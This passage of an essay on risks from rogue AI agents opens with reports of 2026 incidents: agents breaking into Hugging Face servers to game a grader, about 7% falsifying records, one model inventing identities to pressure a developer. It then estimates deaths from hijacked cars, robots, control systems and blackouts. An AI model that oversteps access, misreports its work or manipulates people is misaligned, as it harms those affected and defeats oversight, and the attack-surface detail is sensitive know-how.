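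But we can infer rather little from the small reach about what the agents could have done, because they weren't trying to reach as many machines as possible. The ones that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better test score. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most of the agents had already worked out the answers by cheating. They wrongly believed that a grader would also check how they had got the answers, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that grader. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that this effort gained them nothing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

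The agents reached 41 servers while searching for a hint, but it would be a mistake to treat that number as an upper limit. The more important question is whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, which was outside the scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI.

Some agents that found the message board called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and one of Anthropic's models stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real. But 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in. The attack involved only two models, and copies of the same model tend to reason alike. If one copy can persuade itself to join, most of the others probably can too, so a model's dispositions are another kind of shared flaw.

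An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. During a test by the UK Institute, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software developer. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic later found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Telling the model that it was dealing with real people did not reliably stop it.

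OpenAI has a good argument that ordinary use is safer than these tests. When it reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Those restraints should make incidents much rarer, but the result is less reassuring about a rogue AI, which would resist them. The Medicare and Philadelphia cases also show that an agent can overstep without being given a hacking task.

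In most of these cases, people took weeks or months to notice what the agents were doing, even though the agents made little effort to hide it from them.

Of the organisations in the table that agents broke into, only Hugging Face is known to have caught the intrusion itself. An AI trying to stay hidden would presumably take longer to find. The table also includes only the cases that somebody eventually found, so the true average delay is probably longer than it shows.

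"Little effort to hide" needs a qualification, because Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified part of them, always in small tests, and that at least 20% had shown a clear interest in doing so. In every case they saw, the intended target was the automated grader, with no sign of intent to fool people. But a false record still misleads anyone who relies on it, and the researchers could not rule out that they had missed more sophisticated examples.

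Discovery should get faster. OpenAI has software that checks its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not been running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be slightly generous, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning from the investigation. Still, a day's warning would have mattered a lot, since the attack spread from one server to several clusters in under 13 hours.

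In all these incidents, the agents acted on other people's machines, but the models kept running on computers their developers controlled. This made the incidents easier to end, because the developers could switch the models off. An AI that had copied itself onto outside computers would be much harder to stop. The UK Institute tests for this ability, known as self-replication, by giving models the separate tasks it would require. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, two of the most advanced models of the time succeeded in more than 60% of these tests. The Institute added that no model had spontaneously tried to replicate, and that an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where models would face obstacles that the simplified tests leave out. That judgement predates Mythos 5 and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, so it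 may no longer hold for the strongest systems.

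## How many people could be hurt through vehicles, aircraft and robots?

Nearly all the machines that AI agents broke into during 2026 were servers. Cars, aircraft and robots, unlike servers, can injure people directly, and many of them now take instructions over a network. Cars are by far the most numerous of those heavy and fast enough to kill.

### Connected cars

No reliable worldwide count exists of the cars that accept remote software updates, and counts of connected cars differ widely. The analyst firm Berg Insight found 338 million cars with an active built-in connection at the end of 2025, as I-Connect007 reported. Omdia counted 473.7 million connected vehicles that year, according to Cyprus Mail's *Connected vehicle market to surpass 1 billion units despite upcoming network hurdles* (2026), and Transforma Insights counted 876 million. Some of the gap probably comes from definitions,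 since one firm may count only active connections and another every vehicle with a modem.

Many connected cars can't receive updates remotely. JATO's *What global adoption trends for SDVs reveal about automotive competition* puts the share that can at nearly 90% for battery-electric cars and about 49% for cars with combustion engines. These figures probably describe new cars, so the share among all cars on the road should be lower. Worldwide, the number of cars that can receive remote updates is probably in the low hundreds of millions.

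Individual carmakers publish firmer numbers. BMW can now update 16 million cars in 88 countries, according to *BMW Expands Over-the-Air Updates To 16 Million Vehicles Across 88 Countries* (Potter, 2026). That figure includes every car able to receive an update, whether or not it has installed the latest one (Aubard, 2026, *BMW ouvre les mises à jour à distance*).

Remote updates can change driving functions as well as maps and music. BMW Group's *10 million and counting*, an earlier press release, says they can cover the entire vehicle software, although the customer has to start the installation. IEA's *Vehicle software and software-defined vehicles* lists driver assistance and battery management among the critical functions that manufacturers can improve remotely. MarketsandMarkets' *Over the Air Updates Market worth $17.10 billion by 2033* (2026) describes remote updates to a motor controller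 in a Kia model and to the engine and transmission software in Volvo's heavy trucks. Volvo's trucks can install updates unattended during a driver's break, so driver approval isn't a safeguard in every vehicle.

A hostile command could therefore plausibly cut a car's power, make it accelerate or interfere with its driver assistance. In most cars it couldn't disconnect the brake pedal or the steering wheel, because the pedal still pushes fluid towards the brakes when the electronics fail, and a steel shaft links the steering wheel to the front axle. These safeguards are good but incomplete, because electronics can weaken the brakes or push against the driver's steering, a few recent models have no steering shaft, and a driver at motorway speed may have only a second or two to react.

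### How many cars has one flaw covered?

In July 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States after two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it. They cut its power on a highway and disabled its brakes at low speed, but nobody was hurt. The mobile operator then blocked the remote access on its network.

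The 1.4 million figure counts the cars exposed to the flaw. The researchers showed that they could command one car, but did not show whether anyone could have commanded a million at once. Later flaws affected more cars but gave less control over them.

| Case | Vehicles covered | What the flaw allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler, 2015 | About 1.4 million | Cutting power; disabling brakes at low speed |
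| BMW, 2015 | About 2.2 million | Unlocking doors |
| Kia, 2024 | Millions | Locating, unlocking and starting cars |
| Subaru, 2025 | Millions, in the US, Canada and Japan | Locating, unlocking and starting cars |

Researchers or motoring organisations found all four, and the companies fixed them. A flaw that lets a thief unlock a car doesn't let anyone crash it.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the fix to these cars remotely, through a single update channel. In October 2025 a faulty update caused some hybrid Jeeps to lose power while being driven. These cases of ordinary software faults show that an update can reach millions of cars and that a bad one can disable a moving car, but no documented update has disabled moving cars on that scale.

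### A low and a high estimate for BMW

BMW is the example here because its fleet size is public, and the choice doesn't imply that its cars are less secure than other makers'. The 16 million figure comes from the company, and the other inputs are assumptions.

**Reach.** The low estimate assumes the attacker controls 1% of the fleet, perhaps because the flaw affects one model or because BMW stops a bad update after its first small batch. The high estimate assumes 50%, or 8 million cars, nearly six times as many as in the Jeep recall. Reaching that many would require a flaw shared by several generations of software, since Potter names three operating systems that receive BMW's updates. If the attack came through an update, millions of owners would also need to have accepted it beforehand.

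American drivers spend about an hour a day driving, or 4% of the day. The low estimate assumes that 3% of cars are in motion during the attack. The high estimate assumes that the attacker waits for rush hour in BMW's largest markets, when 10% are in motion.

The low estimate assumes that cars only lose power and that 2% of the moving cars crash, because most drivers would coast to a stop. The high estimate assumes that cars accelerate or lose much of their braking, and that half of the moving cars crash.

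Police in the United States record roughly 6 million crashes a year, and about 40,000 people die in them, or one death for every 150 crashes. The low estimate uses that rate. The high estimate triples it to one death for every 50 crashes, because the crashes would be faster than usual and ambulances couldn't get to them all.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that accept updates | 16,000,000 | 16,000,000 |
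| Cars commanded | 160,000 (1%) | 8,000,000 (50%) |
| Of those, in motion | 4,800 (3%) | 800,000 (10%) |
| Crashes | 96 (2%) | 400,000 (50%) |
| Deaths | Fewer than 1 | 8,000 |

The high estimate is about 12,500 times the low one. Reach accounts for a factor of 50 and the share of cars that crash for a factor of 25, so these are the two numbers most worth improving. The high estimate would be a terrible disaster, with about as many deaths as two and a half days of ordinary road traffic worldwide, which kills more than 3,000 people a day.

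It also assumes a single moment of attack. If the hostile software instead stayed in the cars and took effect whenever somebody drove off, and nobody warned the owners for a whole day, perhaps 70% of the cars would be driven during that time, and the high estimate would rise to 56,000 deaths. Drivers would very likely hear about hundreds of thousands of crashes within a day, but a slower attack, disguised as ordinary accidents, might go unnoticed for longer.

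The estimated number of deaths is proportional to the size of the fleet. Tesla built its 10 millionth car in July 2026 (Electrek, 2026), so the high assumptions would give at most 5,000 deaths for Tesla. For all 338 million cars in Berg Insight's count, they give about 169,000. Reaching all those cars would take a flaw shared by the whole industry, or many separate flaws used together, and there is no documented case of either in the systems that control driving.

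### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are few, but they spend much more of the day driving and have nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the largest American operator, has about 4,000 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Chinese operators such as Baidu and Pony.ai run a few thousand more.

*Robotaxi au Texas* (Tesla Mag, 2026) found that Tesla had registered 1,302 robotaxis in Texas by 11 November and Waymo 1,297, although a registered car isn't necessarily in service. Tesla's total includes 573 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Passengers in a Cybercab can ask the software to stop the car, but they can't brake it themselves.

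Each operator's cars run much the same software, so one flaw can affect a large part of a fleet. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because their software could let them drive past stopped school buses.

If an attacker commanded all 4,000 Waymo cars while half were moving, the crash assumptions from the high BMW estimate would give only 20 deaths. Those assumptions may be too mild, because a car that can recognise pedestrians could also steer towards them. If every moving car killed one person, 2,000 people would die, or 10,000 if the fleet grew to 20,000 cars and half were moving. Waymo says its remote staff advise the cars rather than drive them, which should make such an attack harder for someone who took over only the staff's controls. This arrangement would help less if the driving software were corrupted.

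### Airliners and civilian drones

More than a million people are in the air at any moment. The International Air Transport Association forecast about 5.2 billion airline passengers for 2026, or roughly 14 million a day. If an average flight lasts two to two and a half hours, 1.2 to 1.5 million of them are airborne at once. At about 130 passengers per flight, they would fill 9,000 to 11,000 airliners.

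An attacker who brought down just 1% of 10,000 airliners would kill about 13,000 passengers, more than in the high estimate for BMW. But there is no documented way to take control of an airliner remotely, and nobody on the ground can normally fly one. Aircraft makers separate the flight controls from the passengers' network, and the two pilots can disconnect the autopilot. A false message or a jammed navigation signal can mislead the crew, but they can check their information against other instruments and with air traffic control.

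Pilots are a weaker safeguard when the fault is in the flight-control software. Software that repeatedly pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Authorities around the world grounded the model within days of the second crash, though nearly five months after the first.

A single flaw can affect thousands of airliners. In November 2025 Airbus called for urgent repairs to about 6,000 aircraft of its A320 family after one suddenly lost altitude and several people on board were hurt. Most needed only a software change, which maintenance crews made on the ground. This is slower than updating cars over the air and gives people more chances to notice a bad update before it spreads across the fleet.

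Civilian drones far outnumber airliners but are far less dangerous. The United States had a little over 800,000 registered in 2025. China's aviation regulator counted about 2.2 million at the end of 2024 and recorded nearly 27 million flying hours that year. That works out to an average of about 3,000 drones in the air at any time, or roughly one in 700. Most of the rest were switched off, and a remote command can't charge a drone's battery or take it out of its case.

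A hijacked drone could hit a person, or an aircraft near an airport. Small camera drones often weigh less than a kilogram and fly for about half an hour, so most collisions would injure rather than kill. Farm drones that spray crops can weigh more than 50 kilograms when loaded, and they are a more serious hazard. One Chinese company, DJI, sells most of the world's consumer drones, so a common flaw could cover a large share of them. (Armed military drones are a different matter, because their makers designed them to kill.)

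### Industrial and humanoid robots

Factories were operating 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most are arms bolted to the floor behind a fence. A remote command might swing an arm at the wrong moment or ruin what it is making, but it can't move the arm from its place. Opening the gate or pressing the emergency stop button normally cuts power to the motors, and a well-designed stop circuit doesn't depend on the robot's main software. Some newer "collaborative" robots work beside people without a fence and rely on speed and force limits for safety.

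Accident records show how much the fences help. A 2023 analysis of American workplace records by the epidemiologist Larry Layne found 41 deaths involving robots between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. Many of the victims were doing maintenance on the robot, which often means working inside the fence.

An attack would be worse than an accident because many arms could move at once. If the attacker commanded 10% of the 5 million arms, one in 100 of those had a worker within range, and one in 20 of these workers died, the toll would be 250. These shares are guesses, but the fences would keep the toll low unless far more people were inside them during the attack.

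Humanoid robots can walk or roll out of a work area, but there are still few of them. The International Federation of Robotics counted around 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many went to research institutions or companies collecting training data. Carmakers were testing them in single- or double-digit numbers in their plants.

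Sales have grown quickly since then, but estimates differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that two research firms put worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at 19,100 and more than 22,000, while an industry alliance put shipments from Chinese vendors alone at more than 30,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites another Chinese industry report that claims more than 40,000. Even by the highest count, there are more than 100 industrial robots for every humanoid shipped in those six months.

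*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* says some humanoid robots are ready for simple assembly and inspection, but major technical challenges remain before they can work safely among the public. It adds that short battery life and prices as high as $200,000 in 2024 have held back household use. A robot that struggles with household tasks would be of little use in combat, though it could still injure someone by falling on them.

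The concentration of humanoid robot production in a few companies is more worrying than the number of robots, because one flaw could affect many of them. Two companies, Agibot and Unitree, account for about three-quarters of shipments. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in several Unitree models, including humanoids, that let an attacker take full control of a robot and spread the attack to others nearby.

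### RAND's warning about robots

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument for taking robot numbers seriously in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for RAND. They warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". In their worst case, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any intellectual task that a person can, would take over robots through a weakness that many of them share. The robots would then carry out its instructions intelligently without further guidance.

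According to the paper, the most dangerous robots would combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI. Hardly any robot has all three today. Industrial arms can't move around, cars have no hands, and most drones can carry very little. Humanoids come closest, but there are only tens of thousands of them. A hostile update could make millions of today's machines stop or crash, but it couldn't give them physical abilities they lack.

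Vermeer and colleagues also observe that autonomous vehicles, drones and mobile robots together far outnumber the US government's civilian and military personnel. They conclude that robots will vastly outnumber the officials responsible for protecting the public.

This comparison doesn't measure harm. Cars in the United States already outnumber federal employees by more than 50 to one, and that ratio doesn't predict how many people cars kill. The paper's chart also compares worldwide projections for robots with one country's workforce. Even a correct national ratio would matter only if officials had to deal with the robots one by one. A manufacturer can withdraw an update for its whole fleet, and a network operator can cut off every vehicle at once, as happened with the Jeeps.

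The ratio matters more for recovery. If millions of robots kept moving after people had cut their connections, responders might have to find and disable them one by one, much as technicians had to repair the CrowdStrike machines. The number of people available would then affect how long the harm lasted, although most of them would be owners, mechanics and police officers rather than federal staff.

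The paper's most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks, while other vehicles block the highways and locomotives block the railway. The paper estimates that 1 million people who live or work nearby would be at direct risk from blast, fire or chemicals. The attack would also disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity.

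It is already fairly plausible that a rogue AI could block roads with self-driving cars. Waymo had more than 900 cars in Los Angeles in September 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026). When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets and held up traffic. Several hundred stopped cars could probably obstruct important roads for some hours, until tow trucks cleared them.

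The explosives are a larger obstacle, because hijacked vehicles would only deliver them. The example assumes that the attacker has already obtained a large quantity and that someone, or something, has loaded them into the vehicles.

The 1 million is the number of people at risk, and the paper doesn't estimate how many of them would die. When vapour exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, more than 20 tanks burned and 43 people were injured, but nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday. The explosion in the port of Beirut in 2020 killed more than 200 people in a crowded city. Ten explosions as deadly as Beirut's would kill about 2,000, or 0.2% of the million at risk. A large release of toxic gas could kill many more, but the toll would have to be hundreds of times higher than 2,000 to approach 1 million.

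These criticisms don't undermine the paper's proposals, several of which would reduce a specific factor in the estimate of deaths. Limits on speed and force would reduce the deaths per machine. Allowing updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station would reduce the share of machines an attacker could reach at once.

Carmakers are instead moving toward remote updates, which can spread a repair as quickly as they could spread an attack. BMW repaired its 2.2 million cars over the air in 2015, whereas Fiat Chrysler posted USB sticks to owners or had dealers install the fix. Updating by cable might suit a robot that returns to its charger every night better than a petrol car that visits a dealer once a year.

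### If capable humanoid robots become common

Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026, 250,000 in 2027, 500,000 in 2028, 800,000 in 2029 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Finance.ua's *У світі за рік продали лише 7000 людиноподібних роботів*. The five-year total is 2.84 million. That total is a reasonable number to test, although forecasts for a young industry are often badly wrong and some of the early robots would have worn out by 2030.

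Suppose an attacker commanded 10% of these robots and half of those, or 142,000, were near people. If they were as clumsy as today's robots and killed one person per 100 robots, about 1,400 people would die. If each robot killed one person, 142,000 would die.

The deaths per robot could rise that far because a capable humanoid, unlike a crashed car, could open doors, pick up tools, recharge itself and attack again. The toll would depend much more on how quickly people stopped it. Batteries that last only a few hours would help if people could keep the robots away from chargers. So would an emergency stop that software can't override, if someone could get close enough to press it.

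Capable robots could also make people less necessary. Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, trained humans might be in short supply after an attack. A rogue AI today would need people to maintain the power stations and data centres it runs on. If a few hundred thousand robots could do that work, the AI might no longer need people, who would then lose one of their strongest means of stopping it even if the robots never hurt anyone.

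## What could happen through factories, power, water and hospitals?

Unlike a car or a robot, a waterworks or a power station can kill people many kilometres away just by stopping, and a chemical plant can kill them by releasing what it stores. The computers that run such sites, called industrial control systems, read sensors and then open valves, start pumps or trip circuit breakers, usually without waiting for a person. Their most common component is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that repeats the same few instructions, such as starting a pump whenever the water in a tank falls below a set level.

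### Control systems on the public internet

Security companies scan the internet and count the control systems that respond. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counted roughly 134,000 worldwide in early 2026, including over 40,000 in the United States. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, gives about 180,000 for 2025, but that is a monthly count of internet addresses, and many devices change address often enough that they can be counted more than once. Some responses also come from decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. In August Censys removed some hosts from its count because they probably weren't real control systems. Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* received 311 responses to one scan and kept only 179 after removing likely decoys.

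These figures count exposed devices, and a rogue AI could do harm through far fewer of them. Some of the visible devices only report readings, and others require a password. Many of those that accept commands control nothing dangerous. Censys' *Internet-Connected Industrial Control Systems (Part One)* (2024) counted about 40,000 visible devices in the United States in 2024. More than half ran building controls such as heating, and about 18,000 were more likely to be industrial.

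An attacker who gets into a PLC must also work out what it does in that particular plant. Hannenberg (2025) writes in *Global ICS Exposures* that direct attacks on control systems have been less common than other cyberattacks because they require this expertise. The need for expertise is less of a barrier to an AI that knows the manuals of every common controller.

The counts can also be too low because they leave out every control system behind a company's own network. Attackers have reached such systems by first breaking into the company's office computers, as they did in Ukraine in 2015.

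### The attacks on American waterworks

Events in the summer of 2026 were a fairly good test of how much harm follows when attackers get in. The US cybersecurity agency CISA saw malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July alone, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). That is about one targeted system for every 400 visible American control systems, although the two counts use slightly different units.

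The attackers changed passwords and network addresses, which locked the operators out. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, and some lost water pressure or had flooding, according to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Losing pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. More than 30 of the affected systems were in Minnesota. Officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

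This outcome is reassuring about lockouts, but the attackers don't seem to have tried to poison anyone. The harm to each utility depended on what the controller did and whether staff could run the equipment by hand.

The FBI and EPA also warn that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so an attack that succeeded once could work elsewhere. Some shared weaknesses are more widespread. Umbelino points out that more than 500 hardware makers use the same software, CODESYS, to run their controllers. Warning owners is slow because about 70% of the visible systems connect through consumer or mobile networks. A researcher who finds an exposed pump controller may be able to identify only the phone company.

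### One chemical plant against thousands of thermostats

The number of devices an attacker controls is a poor measure of the harm they could do, because a thermostat and a chemical reactor each count as one device. An attacker could switch off the heating in thousands of office buildings without killing anyone. In December 1984, a single pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas over a crowded city at night. The state government attributed nearly 3,800 deaths to the leak, and some estimates of the eventual toll exceed 15,000.

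Bhopal was an accident, and several of the plant's safety systems were out of service at the time. Well-run plants have relief valves that open under pressure without any computer, and a separate safety system that shuts the process down if the main controls fail. These are good protections, but in 2017 attackers reached the computerised safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. That system was the last automatic protection against a fault causing an explosion or a gas release. It shut the plant down, and nobody was hurt.

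About 12,000 sites in the United States hold enough hazardous chemicals that the government requires them to plan for an accidental release. Few have as many people living next to them as the Bhopal plant did. Ten simultaneous releases, each with Bhopal's official death toll, would kill about 38,000 people, more than four times the high estimate for BMW's cars. A rogue AI would have to attack ten different processes separately, unless the plants shared a safety system with the same flaw.

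Most factories are far less dangerous than that. When a cyberattack stopped Jaguar Land Rover's production for about five weeks in 2025, it cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion but didn't put the public in physical danger. The exceptions are factories whose products keep people alive. One plant in North Carolina made about 60% of the intravenous fluids that American hospitals used. When a hurricane flooded it in September 2024, hospitals across the country rationed fluids and postponed operations.

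### What have blackouts done to people?

Electricity is the service that most of the others need. Four large outages give usable estimates of excess deaths.

| Outage | People without power | Duration | Excess deaths | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, April 2025 | About 45 million | About 10 hours | 167 | 4 |
| New York City, August 2003 | About 8 million | About a day | 90 | 11 |
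| Texas, February 2021 | About 20 million | 42 hours on average | 702 to 814 | 35 to 41 |
| Puerto Rico, from September 2017 | About 3.3 million | Up to 200 days or more | 1,650 to 2,975 | 500 to 900 |

New York City lost power at about 4:10 pm on a hot Thursday and had it back everywhere by the following evening (NYC Health Department, *How power outages affect health*). Officials attributed six deaths to the blackout (Simply Statistics, *The power of power*, 2012). *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated about 90 more deaths on those days than 19 years of records would predict. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and other deaths by 25%.

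The extra deaths probably had many small causes. Lifts and underground trains stopped, so frail people had to climb stairs in the heat. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* reports that ambulances took longer to arrive and pharmacies closed. Anderson and Bell found that the risk of death stayed slightly high for the rest of August. If the blackout had only killed people who were about to die anyway, deaths would have dipped in the following days.

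The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal covered regions with about 55 million people, but the weather was mild. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and found no clear rise in Portugal. Over the full week, the Spanish excess was no longer distinguishable from zero, perhaps because some very frail people died a few days early.

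Even the three-day figure may be partly due to chance. Spain's monitoring system gave a similar estimate of 147 more deaths than expected, but with a range from 35 fewer to 330 more. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) also reports that comparable rises had occurred in earlier years without a blackout.

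A winter storm in February 2021 made Texas's power grid fail, and 69% of Texans lost power. The official death toll is 246, including 161 people who died of cold, 25 who died of existing illnesses that worsened when, for example, dialysis or oxygen stopped, and 19 who died of carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Insurance Journal's *Texas Officials Revise Death Count of 2021 Winter Storm to 246* (2022).

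Statistical estimates are about three times as high. BuzzFeed News estimated 702 deaths, with a range of 426 to 978, according to WSWS's *Data analysis estimates 700 deaths in Texas from Winter Storm Uri* (2021). The economist Ariel Karlinsky estimated 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). He found no similar rise in deaths in neighbouring states that had bad weather but kept their power, which is good evidence that the outage was mostly responsible. Cold still explains why the death rate per million was three or four times New York's.

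Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017. Restoring power to most residents took more than 200 days, and after a month only 9 of the 68 hospitals had it back, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. The storm also interrupted water and sanitation for about half the population, so the lack of electricity can't have caused all the deaths that followed.

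*Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* counts 1,650 more deaths in the six months after the hurricane than in the same months a year earlier. This probably understates excess deaths, because well over 100,000 people had left the island and any deaths among them would have happened elsewhere. A George Washington University study that adjusted for their departure estimated 2,975 excess deaths, compared with the government's count until then of 64.

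### From one city to a whole country

New York's 90 deaths among 8 million people come to 11.25 per million. At that rate, a one-day national blackout would kill about 3,400 people in a population of 300 million, roughly that of the United States. Spain's rate would give about 1,100 deaths. The Texan rate would give between 10,500 and 12,200 for an outage of nearly two days in severe cold.

A one-day national blackout would therefore probably kill thousands of people, not hundreds of thousands. The estimate is about the same if people cut the power themselves to stop an AI. Such a blackout would also be hard to cause, because the mainland United States has three largely separate grids and roughly 3,000 electricity companies with varied equipment.

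For a longer outage, Puerto Rico's rates applied to 300 million people give 150,000 to 270,000 deaths over about six months. That is 44 to 80 times the one-day figure, but Puerto Rico's daily toll was only 2.5 to 5.5 deaths per million people, less than half of New York's rate. Many residents got their power back well before the six months were over, so the rate per day spent without power was higher, but there is no sign of the rising death rate expected in a long outage as reserves run out.

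Part of the explanation may be that the frailest people die first. Among residents of Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma in 2017, mortality was roughly 25% higher after a week but only about 10% higher after a month, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. But most of those homes would have had their power back by then.

The larger reason is that Puerto Rico had outside help. Ships and aircraft brought fuel, food, generators and repair crews. Some dialysis centres brought in water filters and medical supplies from the mainland, and people who couldn't cope could leave. If the whole United States lost power for months, help would have to come from other countries, which could supply only a small part of what 300 million people need.

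Water would run short first. Most systems store about a day's supply in tanks and towers, and after that they need pumps. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes how the city's buildings of more than six floors lost their drinking water in 2003 when the electric pumps stopped. Without power for treatment plants, untreated sewage would flow into the rivers that supply many cities with drinking water, and diarrhoeal diseases would spread among people with little clean water.

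Generators could keep some pumps going, but only while they had fuel, and the refineries, pipelines and filling stations that supply it need electricity. Texas had a similar problem in 2021, when power cuts stopped equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which then generated even less. American hospitals commonly plan for 96 hours without outside supplies. After that they would compete for diesel with waterworks, telephone networks and food lorries.

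Shops hold a few days' food and depend on refrigerated warehouses. The country would still have plenty of food in principle, since its maize harvest alone exceeds a tonne per person a year. But most of that grain is far from the cities, and people would have to move and mill it without the usual fuel, payments or communications.

The difference between a one-day and a one-month blackout is easiest to quantify in medicine. About 500,000 Americans are on dialysis, and most patients who stop it die within a week or two. A one-day blackout would delay a session, but if dialysis stopped everywhere for a month, most of those patients would die. Their deaths alone would be more than 100 times the one-day estimate. People who need insulin would also die as supplies ran out. A national outage of several months with little outside help could plausibly kill millions, but nobody can reliably estimate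 the toll because no modern country has been through one.

### Would 90% of Americans die in a year?

The most quoted number for a very long outage is far higher, at 90% of Americans dead. In July 2008 William Graham, the chairman of a US commission on electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electronics), testified to a House committee. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett had been reading the manuscript of William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, in which 90% of Americans are dead a year after such an attack, and asked whether that was realistic. Graham thought it was in the right range. He said the country had no experience of such a loss, but that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population. Other advocates of protecting the grid have since repeated the claim, usually as "up to 90%".

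This is a guess about how many people the land could feed without modern infrastructure, and it doesn't come from a model of who would die and when. It is also hard to reconcile with history. The United States had 76 million people in 1900, when hardly any homes had electricity. In the mid-1930s, American farms fed a country of more than 120 million, though only about one farm in ten had electricity.

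That comparison is too optimistic in some ways. Farms in 1900 had horses, hand tools and people who knew how to use them, and a much larger share of the population lived near where its food was grown. In the 1930s, cities and factories had electricity even if farms didn't. A modern country couldn't go back to either arrangement within a few weeks.

Critics have mostly disputed the premise that the power would stay off everywhere for a year. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, concluded in 2019 that a single high-altitude explosion could black out a region of several states but would probably not bring down the whole national grid, and would damage only a small number of large transformers. Utilities have an interest in that conclusion because they might have to pay for extra protection. It also leaves open how many people would die if a year-long national blackout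 did happen.

A blackout lasting months would be harder to cause by cyberattack in one respect, because operators can close a breaker again in seconds if nothing is damaged. The attacker would have to keep undoing repairs or break equipment that takes a long time to replace. Breaking equipment remotely is possible in principle. In a 2007 test, the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator using only commands sent over a network. Large transformers are the worst case, since a utility that orders one today often waits two years or more. Nobody has shown that an attacker could destroy hundreds of them remotely, and utilities would ration whatever power they had, giving priority to water and hospitals.

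The 90% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit for an unlikely event. Even at that limit, about 30 million Americans would survive, along with most people in other countries. A rogue AI would also lose every American data centre it was using once the backup fuel ran out, unless it had kept some power for itself.

### Deaths in hospitals under attack

Hospitals can lose their computers even when they still have power. The best-known case is the WannaCry worm of 2017, which infected 34 hospital trusts in England (a trust runs one or more hospitals) and disrupted another 46. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that the infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients that week and cancelled some 13,500 outpatient appointments. It found no rise in deaths.

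This result is weaker than it looks, because the study counted only deaths in emergency departments. England had 310 of those that week, while several thousand patients would normally die on hospital wards in the same time. The average trust had about 0.3 emergency department deaths a day, and the comparison between infected and uninfected trusts was uncertain by 0.1 either way, so a rise of roughly a third could have gone undetected. The attack was also short, because a researcher found a way on the first evening to stop the worm from spreading.

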